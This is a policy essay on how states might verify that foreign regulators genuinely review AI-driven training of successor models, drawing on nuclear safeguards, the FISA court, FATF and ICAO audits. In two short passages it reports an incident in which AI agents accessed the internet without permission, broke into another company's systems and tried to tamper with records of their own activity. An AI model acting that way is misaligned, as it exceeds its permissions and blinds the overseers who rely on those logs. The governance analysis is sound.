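# Verifying that foreign regulators genuinely review and restrict AI-driven training of successor models

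## What one state would have to confirm about another's regulator

Governments that fear a race to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI) could agree that each one's regulator will approve or block the riskiest training runs on its territory. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. If one were, each party would need a way to check that the others' regulators review these runs rather than automatically approve them all.

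Suppose states A and B have signed an agreement. A's regulator announces that it has reviewed and approved a run in which several thousand AI agents will write the code, choose the experiments and train a company's next model. The one-page announcement gives the developer's name, the date and the outcome, but leaves out the tests, which A regards as secret. B must decide whether a review took place, but the announcement would look the same whether the regulator spent three months on a rigorous examination or an official signed the approval on the afternoon the file arrived.

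*Successor training* is the training of a new AI model meant to replace or surpass the developer's current one. It is *AI-driven* when AI systems, not people, do most of the design, coding, experiments or decisions. The *regulator* is the national body with power to approve, restrict or block a training run. The *verifier* is whoever abroad wants to confirm that the regulator uses that power, which is state B in this case but could be an international body acting for many states. *Compute* means computing power used for AI. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. An ordinary AI chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and some 29,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that rate for 100 days would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP.

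B's first reason to care about A's reviews is how quickly AI could improve once it does AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Their co-authors include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies closest to closing that loop. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but fades if it is below 1 because new ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. The historical estimates they rely on put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If it stayed there once AI did all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would run ten times faster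 within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth at today's pace would take five weeks. The data are thin and the models simple, and the paper finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the loop. A neighbouring state may still want a say in the outcome, even if it doesn't think it likely.

Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this might threaten it or strike first. Accidents also cross borders. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work separately on hacking tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company.

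State A has a motive to cheat. If B's regulator restrains B's developers while A's only pretends to restrain its own, A gains the lead that both states had agreed to forgo. A's regulator could pretend by *rubber-stamping*, which means approving training without an examination that could have changed the outcome. A state that suspects its rival of rubber-stamping has little reason to keep restraining its own companies.

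### The four links of a genuine review

A genuine review has four steps. The run must reach the regulator (*submission*), someone competent must examine it (*assessment*), the regulator must base its decision on the findings (*decision*), and the developer must obey that decision (*enforcement*). B wants to know whether all four happened, because if any one fails, the run is as unrestricted as it would be without a review.

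The simplest way for submission to fail is that a developer never files, which doesn't require a secret data centre. Companies can keep improving the same model with further training after the main run. Chan and colleagues mention this as a way around the length of big runs. If a company calls every such round an update, it formally has no successor to submit. A lenient regulator could accept that reading and then truthfully report that it had examined every run it received.

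Assessment is probably the easiest step to fake, because officials can produce the paperwork without doing the review. They can restate the developer's own safety report on government letterhead and run no tests themselves. Well-meaning officials may also not understand what they are reading, and their file would be hard to tell from a dishonest one. AI-driven training makes this worse. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose the expertise to spot problems in it. Even the developer's staff may then be unable to explain to an examiner why the agents built the model as they did.

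A thorough examination can still have no effect on the decision, since ministers afraid of falling behind may have promised approval before it began. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that a government might use its powers to slow every company except one it favours. B would then see real refusals, with reasons attached, while the training run that worried it went ahead.

The regulator has to enforce its conditions for as long as the training run lasts, which at present can be three months or more. Suppose it approves a run on the conditions that a person signs off each change the agents make to the training method and that the run stops at 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer can quietly drop the sign-offs in week three, or continue past the limit in another building under another project name. The AI agents may also breach the conditions without the company choosing to. The agents in the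 Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity, and an enforcement officer would depend on such records.

### What national bodies may do, and what outsiders can see

State A's regulator is still hypothetical. No published law in the United States, the European Union, China or the United Kingdom gives any public body a general power to refuse a training run. The powers officials do have concern the release of finished models.

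In the United States, developers submit models for federal review voluntarily, under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the Director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and may give it access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, and "development" covers training. The law and policy site Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have gone further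 without citing an existing statute, which it did not do, or getting a new one from Congress. An earlier order, which President Biden signed in 2023 and Trump revoked in January 2025, had required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Events soon went beyond the text. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, sets out this sequence and concludes that the steps together amount to licensing that is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) repeated that description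 in October in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, and listed what outsiders could not yet answer about the system, including which models it covers. His think tank is a sharp critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement that it had held back a planned open launch because officials asked supports his main point.

The description fits releases but not training, since in both episodes the companies had already built the models. The June action still shows which links outsiders can see. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), and the decision had no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind it. Anyone could see the decision and its enforcement, but not the assessment, if officials made one. Transformer's writer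 could not tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or dislike of the company, and a foreign government would have had no better means of telling.

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the start of August and has kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on White House meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Even the companies that commented on a draft are working essentially from memory, according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026).

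The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key papers. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The group had also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority behind the scheme.

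Officials have also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that evaluates models before release, to pause publishing its reports on them while the June order takes effect, according to Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal. Allies seem to have no better access than the public. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access to models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and in October Conner still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an open question.

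**European Union.** The EU's AI Act comes closest to putting training before a public authority. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore receive notice during the run, which provides part of the submission link. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and it can fine developers that don't comply. However, the powers to restrict, withdraw and recall concern a model's availability on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is sold or put into service. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as carrying systemic risk, but the technical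 files stay confidential. Chan and colleagues argue that compulsory reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what companies should measure, citing the EU's code of practice and the California and New York statutes.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, also apply at release. Before a company offers the public a service capable of swaying opinion, it must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Measures include rules on training data, but they exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they don't cover a successor model used only inside the company. The Administration publishes the names of services that have completed the filing. From this, a foreign reader can learn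 that a process exists, but almost nothing about how hard it is to pass. The written rules may also be a poor guide to what the government can do. Beijing has enough control over its companies that it could probably stop a training run with a phone call, much as Washington found a way to pull two models without a licensing law, and a foreign state would have no record of the call to examine.

**United Kingdom.** Britain has one of the leading AI testing bodies but no AI regulator. The page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes the institute as a research organisation inside a government ministry. The institute depends on companies' willingness to give it access, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its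 latest model from it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of leading developers, and Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, is among those still urging the government to deliver them. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

The institute can speak frankly in public. In November its two directors told the prime minister that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is accelerating development, though they called the eventual extent highly uncertain. Questioning the institute is harder. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A foreign verifier with no standing in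 British law could expect to wait longer. Of the four links, Britain can supply assessment for developers that agree to it, but it cannot follow that assessment with a decision.

Powers over a model's release don't cover its internal use to train a successor. Companies use their newest systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues point out. A model used mainly to build the next one could do that work for months without any outside customers. B could follow every official act of all four governments and still learn nothing about such a training run.

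### Calls for an institution that can verify

Political demand for verification rose in the autumn of 2026. The joint statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on the Finnish president's website on 21 September. Its 22 signatories are leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, and they include Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada and Lawrence Wong of Singapore. They want companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

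Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported the next day that 21 countries had signed, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. These absences matter more than the number of signatories, because the companies with a clear lead in AI are American and their best-known foreign competitors are Chinese. The signatories are therefore mostly states that would do the verifying, and the two states whose reviews they would most want to check have promised them nothing. The leaders also did not specify what the institution should verify. Testing before deployment is a check on release, so a treaty could verify it very well without covering training at all.

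Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham warned about successor training, calling systems that could build themselves without human control a dangerous tipping point.

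Burnham went a little further in front of MPs that day, suggesting that the independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, who was questioning him, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, and asked whether the companies would really cooperate. Burnham answered that the companies themselves had told him intervention was needed.

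Both men were talking about developers. Under a compact on these terms, outside experts might find out whether A's companies manage their risks, which B would value. But B still would not see how A's regulator reached its decision, and the four guardrails do not require A to have a regulator.

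## Why an approval is harder to verify than a stockpile

Governments have been checking one another's promises about nuclear weapons for more than fifty years, so their methods are a natural starting point for an AI treaty. Nearly all of those promises concern objects that inspectors can go and look at, such as missiles a state has agreed to limit or uranium it has agreed to keep out of bombs. State B, however, wants to confirm that officials in state A examined a training run and could have stopped it. That review is an event in an office, and it lacks most of the properties that make uranium easy to check.

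### Kilograms and examinations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, runs the largest system for verifying stockpiles. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 on-site verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

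Most of this work supports a form of bookkeeping. The operator of a nuclear plant takes the amount found at the last stocktaking, adds what has arrived since and subtracts what has left. The operator then measures what is physically there. The IAEA calls the gap between the two figures *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg, so if the operator measures 517 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. MUF should be zero at a site that holds its material as separate, countable items, such as fuel rods. A plant that handles powders and liquids will nearly always show some gap because measurements are imprecise, so inspectors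 work out whether the gap is bigger than measurement error could explain. They test the operator's instruments, take their own samples and match each shipment against the receiving plant's records.

A stockpile can be measured in kilograms or warheads. New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549. B can also count A's approvals, but it needs to know whether the examinations behind them could have changed the outcome, and there is no unit for that. If A's regulator reports twelve approvals, its officials may have carried out twelve real examinations, or two, or none.

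Nuclear material also lasts a long time. Uranium-235, for example, has a half-life of about 700 million years. An examination ends, leaving a file, the examiners' memories and perhaps logs of the tests they ran. The finished model lasts too if the developer keeps it, but its existence is not evidence that anyone reviewed the training.

Stockpiled material lasts, so an inspector who doubts last year's figure can weigh the same cylinder again or send a sample to another laboratory. B could try something similar by asking its own experts to go through A's file a year later and run the same tests on the same model. That would usefully show whether A's regulator made a defensible decision. But B suspects that the regulator never examined the run, and the experts could not settle that from the decision alone, because a lazy official who approves everything will approve some safe runs, while a careful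 one may approve a run that B's experts would have refused.

Paperwork matters in verifying both approvals and stockpiles, and states can forge it. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes records that overstate shipments or understate receipts, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for the duration of an inspection. But a forger who takes 25 kg of material out of a vault has to make the vault's contents match the records. New START also checked declarations against physical objects. Each side declared how many warheads it had deployed, and inspectors could choose a missile and count its reentry vehicles (the casings that hold the warheads). NTI's *New START Treaty* describes 18 inspections a year for each side, ten of them at sites with deployed weapons, where inspectors had the right to make this count on one missile.

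An approval leaves little evidence besides paperwork, so B would have no physical stockpile to check the paperwork against. The closest substitute is the records that real testing leaves with other parties, such as the developer's logs of when examiners used the model and how much computing they used. Those records are harder to fake than a report, though a developer cooperating with the regulator could fake them.

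Nuclear inspectors also know how large a loss of material they have to detect, and how quickly. The IAEA works with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, from 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal to one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel. Nobody has agreed how many examiners, tests or weeks a regulator should devote to reviewing an AI-driven training run. International assessors rate how effectively national authorities supervise banks and airlines, but no such scale exists for the supervision of AI training.

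These difficulties fall mainly on two of the four links, assessment and decision, which consist of what officials read, thought and were free to do. The other two, submission and enforcement, have a physical side. A training run needs chips and electricity whether or not anyone submits it for review, and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is a quantity, much like a limit of 1,550 warheads.

### What B could learn from a string of approvals

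If B cannot watch the reviews, it might look at their outcomes. A regulator that examines training runs properly should sometimes refuse one or scale it back, so an unbroken string of approvals looks suspicious. How suspicious it is depends on how often a genuine regulator would object.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. B starts with no opinion and gives A's regulator an even chance of being genuine. A genuine regulator restricts a share *q* of the applications it decides, and a sham one restricts none. If each decision is independent of the others, a genuine regulator will approve *n* applications in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A sham one will do so every time. Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how well it predicts what happened, then gives the chance that the regulator is genuine after *n* unrestricted approvals:

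P(genuine) = (1 − *q*)ⁿ / [(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1]

A genuine regulator that restricts 20 per cent of applications would approve five in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance that A's regulator is genuine is then 0.33 divided by 1.33, or about 25 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for ten approvals and for a more lenient genuine regulator, and the number of approvals B would need before the chance fell below 5 per cent.

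| Share a genuine regulator restricts | Chance it is genuine after 5 approvals | After 10 approvals | Approvals needed to fall below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 10% | 14 |
| 5% | 44% | 37% | 58 |

B doesn't know which row applies, because no country has yet run a regulator of this kind and there is no record of how often a competent one objects. B's conclusion also depends on how much it trusted A at the start. With *q* at 20 per cent, five approvals would lower an ally's confidence in A's good faith from 80 per cent to 57 per cent and a rival's from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, even though both reasoned correctly from the same record.

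In practice B would learn even less than the table suggests, partly because frontier training runs are few. If A has four leading developers and each files two runs a year, B will wait more than seven years for 58 decisions. By then the officials will have moved on and the models will be quite different, so the early approvals will be poor evidence about the current regulator. The decisions also won't be independent, since four applications from one company, all using the same training method, are closer to one decision than to four.

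Applicants also learn what the regulator will accept, and they withdraw or amend weak proposals before it decides. Suppose the regulator objects to 20 proposals in every 100, and the developers fix 15 of them before the formal decision. Only 5 will appear in the record as restrictions. The bottom row of the table now applies, although this regulator objects as often as the one in the top row, and after five approvals B should put the chance that the regulator is genuine at 44 per cent. If the developers fix all 20, a genuine regulator and a sham one have identical records, and B stays at 50 per cent however many approvals it sees. An effective regulator might well have this record, because developers would avoid sending it anything it would refuse.

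The sham regulator can also improve its record by refusing runs that nobody wanted. A friendly company files a plan it never meant to carry out, and officials reject it with forty pages of reasons. If B assumes that a sham regulator never refuses anything, this one refusal will make B certain that the regulator is genuine. Suppose instead that a sham regulator stages refusals for 10 per cent of applications, while a genuine one restricts 20 per cent. After nine approvals and one refusal, the chance that A's regulator is genuine is about 41 per cent, slightly lower than B's starting estimate. A refusal is better evidence when it sets back something A wants, for instance by stopping the leading developer's main project. But B would have to know which projects mattered to A, and A has good reason to keep that vague.

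### A court that approves nearly everything

Americans have argued over whether their Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court genuinely reviews the applications it approves. The court decides in secret whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of being spies or terrorists. In 2013, after leaks by the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden drew attention to the court, critics called it a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99 per cent of applications. Taken at face value, that record is strong evidence for the critics. If a genuine court would restrict even 5 per cent of applications, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of approving a hundred in a row.

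The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in letters to members of Congress that the 99 per cent figure covered only final applications (Walton 2013). Government lawyers normally had to submit a draft at least seven days earlier. A lawyer on the court's staff read it, telephoned the Justice Department with questions and wrote an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge on duty. The staff lawyer then passed the judge's preliminary view to the government, which could add information, change its request, ask for a hearing, proceed unchanged or drop the application. The government often altered or dropped an application after hearing that the judge would probably not approve it, and dropped applications were not counted in the statistics.

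In July 2013 Walton could say only that the court sought more information or modified the terms in a "significant percentage" of cases. By October his staff had counted the cases and found that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters over the three months to the end of September, excluding corrections of typing errors. The Japan Times' *U.S. spy court lists changes it forces in surveillance requests* (2013) reported that the court released the figure to rebut the charge of rubber-stamping.

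Walton also compared his court with the judges who handle wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases, whose procedure he described as very similar. Between 2008 and 2012 those judges turned down 5 of 13,593 applications, about one in 2,700. The low refusal rate could mean that they also settle their objections before the formal decision, or that American judges are generally lenient about wiretaps, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

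The 24.4 per cent is fairly good evidence that somebody was reading the applications, but much weaker evidence that the reading restrained the government. Walton himself warned that the court was trying to measure informal conversations, and that it could be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. Adding a page of facts about a suspect could count as a substantive change, and so could shortening the surveillance. Vladeck, a legal scholar whom CIO quoted at the time, thought the figure practically useless without knowing what the court had objected to, and doubted that the objections were forceful. Texas Public Radio (2013) also noted from the letters that the court's staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which could be a sign of persistent questioning or of a court working too closely with the people it was meant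 to check.

State B would be in a weaker position than these critics. Walton was answering legislators who could rewrite his court's powers, so he had a good deal to lose by misleading them. State A's regulator could mislead B with the same percentage at very little risk. The episode still suggests that B should ask to see case files. A treaty that required only totals of approvals and refusals would have revealed the 99 per cent but not the 24.4 per cent. The court kept its lawyers' analyses and its judges' notes on every application, and a foreign inspector would learn more from even a sample of such files than from either figure.

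### Judgement in stockpile checks

Nuclear inspectors rely partly on inference, as B would have to. They can confirm the uranium a state has declared, but they have to infer whether it has hidden more, and the IAEA is open about this. When a state has accepted the additional protocol, which gives the agency wider access, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It does so once it has found nothing that, "in its judgement", would be a cause for concern. According to an EU statement on the agency's work in 2025, the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the protocol, for which counting declared material had not been enough.

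Inspectors can quickly lose the ability to count even a stockpile, as happened in Iran. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its governing board, the IAEA estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent a year earlier, enough for about ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The inspectors then left, and Iran has not let them back into the damaged plants. The agency can no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile. The uranium is as durable as before, but nobody can measure it again without access.

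The IAEA does not know exactly where one of Iran's declared plants is. Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Officials have had to rely on satellite images, which earlier this year showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium.

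New START also involved judgement, some of it in the counting rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), the two sides counted the actual warheads on each missile but treated every bomber as carrying one, so the limit of 1,550 warheads was partly a convention. Verification required more judgement after Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department then concluded that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The United States based this conclusion on *national technical means* (a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites and intercepted signals), without inspectors counting warheads on site.

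States have had to decide before how much of this doubt to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a seismologist, and Daley reads both as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

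The difference between verifying a stockpile and verifying an approval is therefore one of degree, though a large one. In Iran the agency knows what it is looking for and roughly how much of it there should be, and access to the right tunnels would probably settle most of the question within weeks. Even if B had every file from A's regulator and interviewed every official, it would still have to judge whether the review could have ended in a refusal. Nuclear inspectors rely on judgement mostly for what a state may have hidden, whereas B would need it even for the training runs that A had declared.

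## The view that the regulator itself should be audited

If B cannot judge each of A's approvals, it could have outside experts audit the regulator that issues them. The experts would visit every few years, study the regulator's legal powers, interview its staff and read some of its files. If they found it competent and independent, B would rely on its approvals until the next visit. Governments already audit one another's regulators in aviation, finance, medicines and nuclear safety, so there is a record of how well such audits work.

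### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea in detail for AI. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), modeled on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The IAIO would certify countries by checking their national regulators, which would deal with the companies. A national regulator can act quickly against a company that breaks the rules, whereas the IAEA has to refer a serious breach to the UN Security Council, where the great powers may disagree about it for months.

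To earn a certificate, a country would have to run three licensing schemes. A developer would need a licence for each *model* trained with more than a set amount of compute (the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP). It would apply before training began and tell the regulator what methods, data and hardware it planned to use. The regulator would have the technical means to check that the run took place on that hardware. The *company* would need a separate licence, which would depend on its security and its record of obeying earlier rules. Any *data centre* with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need a licence. Its operator could not supply computing to unlicensed companies or projects, and would have to account for every chip it had bought and report customers who trained frontier models.

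Together, the licences give the regulator some leverage over whether developers file, because a developer that failed to file would still need a data centre willing to risk its own licence by hosting the run.

IAIO assessors would check whether a country had written the standards into law and whether it could reliably enforce them. They would probably also rate results, as assessors of money-laundering controls do. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from a country that failed, and they could refuse to sell that country chips.

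Trager and colleagues would go further and make these trade bans a condition of certification. States usually find it hard to punish a treaty-breaker because each would rather leave it to the others. If the bans were already in every member's law, punishment would follow by default unless governments acted to prevent it. The paper cites research which found that treaties backed by trade or financial measures are the most likely to achieve their aims. Trager and colleagues also concede that the arrangement could break down if one or two large markets left.

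The proposal appeals to a state like A mainly because it keeps foreigners away from its companies. Establishing that a frontier model is safe will probably require learning how the company built it. Trager and colleagues think that an international body with such access would probably spread the techniques, and they mention a belief that some states used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under certification, foreign assessors would study A's officials, and only those officials would see the training methods.

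The paper acknowledges that this protection is incomplete, because the IAIO would also have to write the standards. To set a sensible limit in FLOP, for example, the IAIO must know what developers can now achieve with a given amount of computing, and a company that had just found a way to use a tenth as much would not want to disclose it. The paper suggests confidentiality agreements, private briefings for the organisation's head, and adopting some standards on a state's recommendation without hearing the technical reasons. It expects these measures to ease the problem but not fully solve it.

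Secrecy also limits what the assessors can learn. If they can't see how a company trained its model, they will struggle to tell whether A's examiners understood it. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company, and said that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not be as credible. Trager and colleagues quote him to support a service in which the IAIO would monitor companies directly for countries that asked it to, mainly small ones. The United States and China would continue to inspect their own companies.

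The proposal assumed in 2023 that the leading AI states would soon license developers at home, which would give the IAIO something to certify. That assumption is weaker three years later, because none of the four governments discussed earlier has a general power to refuse a training run.

A further objection is that trade bans may not deter AI-driven successor training. They hurt a country that wants to sell AI products, but a company that keeps its best model in-house to build the next one is not selling it. A government that expects a decisive lead from that work may accept losing some exports. Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that the scheme also excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so A could put the run under its defence ministry. Trager and Harack have since turned to this harder problem,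 leading a long study in 2025 of how states that distrust each other could verify AI agreements, much of it about checks on data centres.

### Better laws than practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the models for the IAIO, is an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and organises countries' assessments of one another. Assessors compare each country's laws and institutions with 40 recommendations, and separately use 11 outcomes to rate how well its system works. One of these outcomes is whether supervisors make banks and other firms comply with the rules.

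Jurisdictions score much higher for having adequate rules than for applying them effectively. By the end of 2021, assessors had completed reports on 120 of 205 jurisdictions. FATF (2022) found that 76 per cent had satisfactorily implemented the 40 recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Only 10 per cent supervised firms effectively, and 97 per cent had low or moderate marks for how well private firms prevented money laundering. The closest comparison is on the rules about who really owns a company, where both marks cover the same subject. On those rules, 52 per cent of jurisdictions had adequate laws and 9 per cent applied them effectively. FATF complained that many countries were taking a "tick box" approach to legislation.

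If AI regulators followed the same pattern, an audit limited to the law would pass most of the ineffective ones. FATF's assessors did find the gap between law and practice, so outsiders can tell a working supervisor from one that exists only on paper, at least across a whole financial system with thousands of firms and years of case records.

FATF can put a weak country on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks wary of it. It has been more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States their lowest mark for preventing the misuse of anonymous companies, but FATF did not list it. The United States then passed a law that made companies disclose their owners, and in 2024 FATF raised its mark for legal compliance. A year later the US Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement, so the raised mark no longer described the law accurately.

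The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition in use from 2022 to 2024, and mark each as satisfactory or not. If a state cannot produce enough evidence, it fails the question. The overall score is a simple percentage:

Score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

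A state that satisfied the auditors on 553 of 790 applicable questions would score 70 per cent. The questions cover eight elements of oversight, from basic aviation law to whether the authority makes airlines fix the problems it finds.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results* puts the world average score at 68.7 per cent at the end of 2024. States averaged 78.3 per cent for their aviation law, 63.1 per cent for continuing surveillance of airlines and others, and 57.1 per cent for resolving safety problems. Over the previous ten years, their scores for laws, regulations, organisation, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points, while their scores for licensing, surveillance and resolving problems rose by only 3.7. Governments evidently find it easier to write rules and train staff than to make an industry comply. ICAO's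 *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* reports that the average rose to 69 per cent in 2025 and that resolving problems was still among the weakest areas.

Aviation also has the trade penalty that Trager and colleagues want for AI. ICAO cannot ban anyone from flying, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines if it judges that the country's authority falls short of ICAO's standards. Audits can also help governments that want to improve. After a 2016 audit raised a serious concern about oversight in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO and experts from four countries trained officials there, and the concern was eventually resolved. ICAO partly credits the audits for the long fall in fatal accidents. That is plausible, but aircraft technology improved over the same years, and the accident figures don't show how much each contributed.

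ICAO audits its members infrequently. It has 193 member states and carried out 42 full or partial audits in the three years to the end of 2024, alongside workshops, follow-up visits and desk checks. At that rate it would need almost 14 years to audit every member once, although it visits riskier states sooner. It postponed ten activities at the request of the states concerned.

Scores can change a great deal between visits. In 89 repeat audits over ten years, scores rose in 50, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. A lower score does not always mean danger. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported that its own score had fallen to 70.05 per cent, although the auditors had identified no significant safety issues. The authority has an interest in presenting the result that way, but if it is right, B should be careful about reading much into a difference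 of a few points between two regulators.

### Watching inspectors at work

American and European officials went further when deciding whether to rely on each other's drug factory inspections. They accompanied the inspectors into the factories, which is the closest any of these audits has come to checking the assessment link directly.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes how the agency assessed EU countries' inspectorates. EU countries already audited one another's inspectorates against 78 indicators, and the auditors watched each inspectorate inspect a factory. FDA staff observed these audits. The FDA then assessed each inspectorate itself, reading conflict-of-interest policies, training records, lists of factories and a sample of past inspection reports. It considered whether the inspectorate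 had the legal power, money, trained people and independence to find dangerous manufacturing and stop it, and did not require procedures identical to its own.

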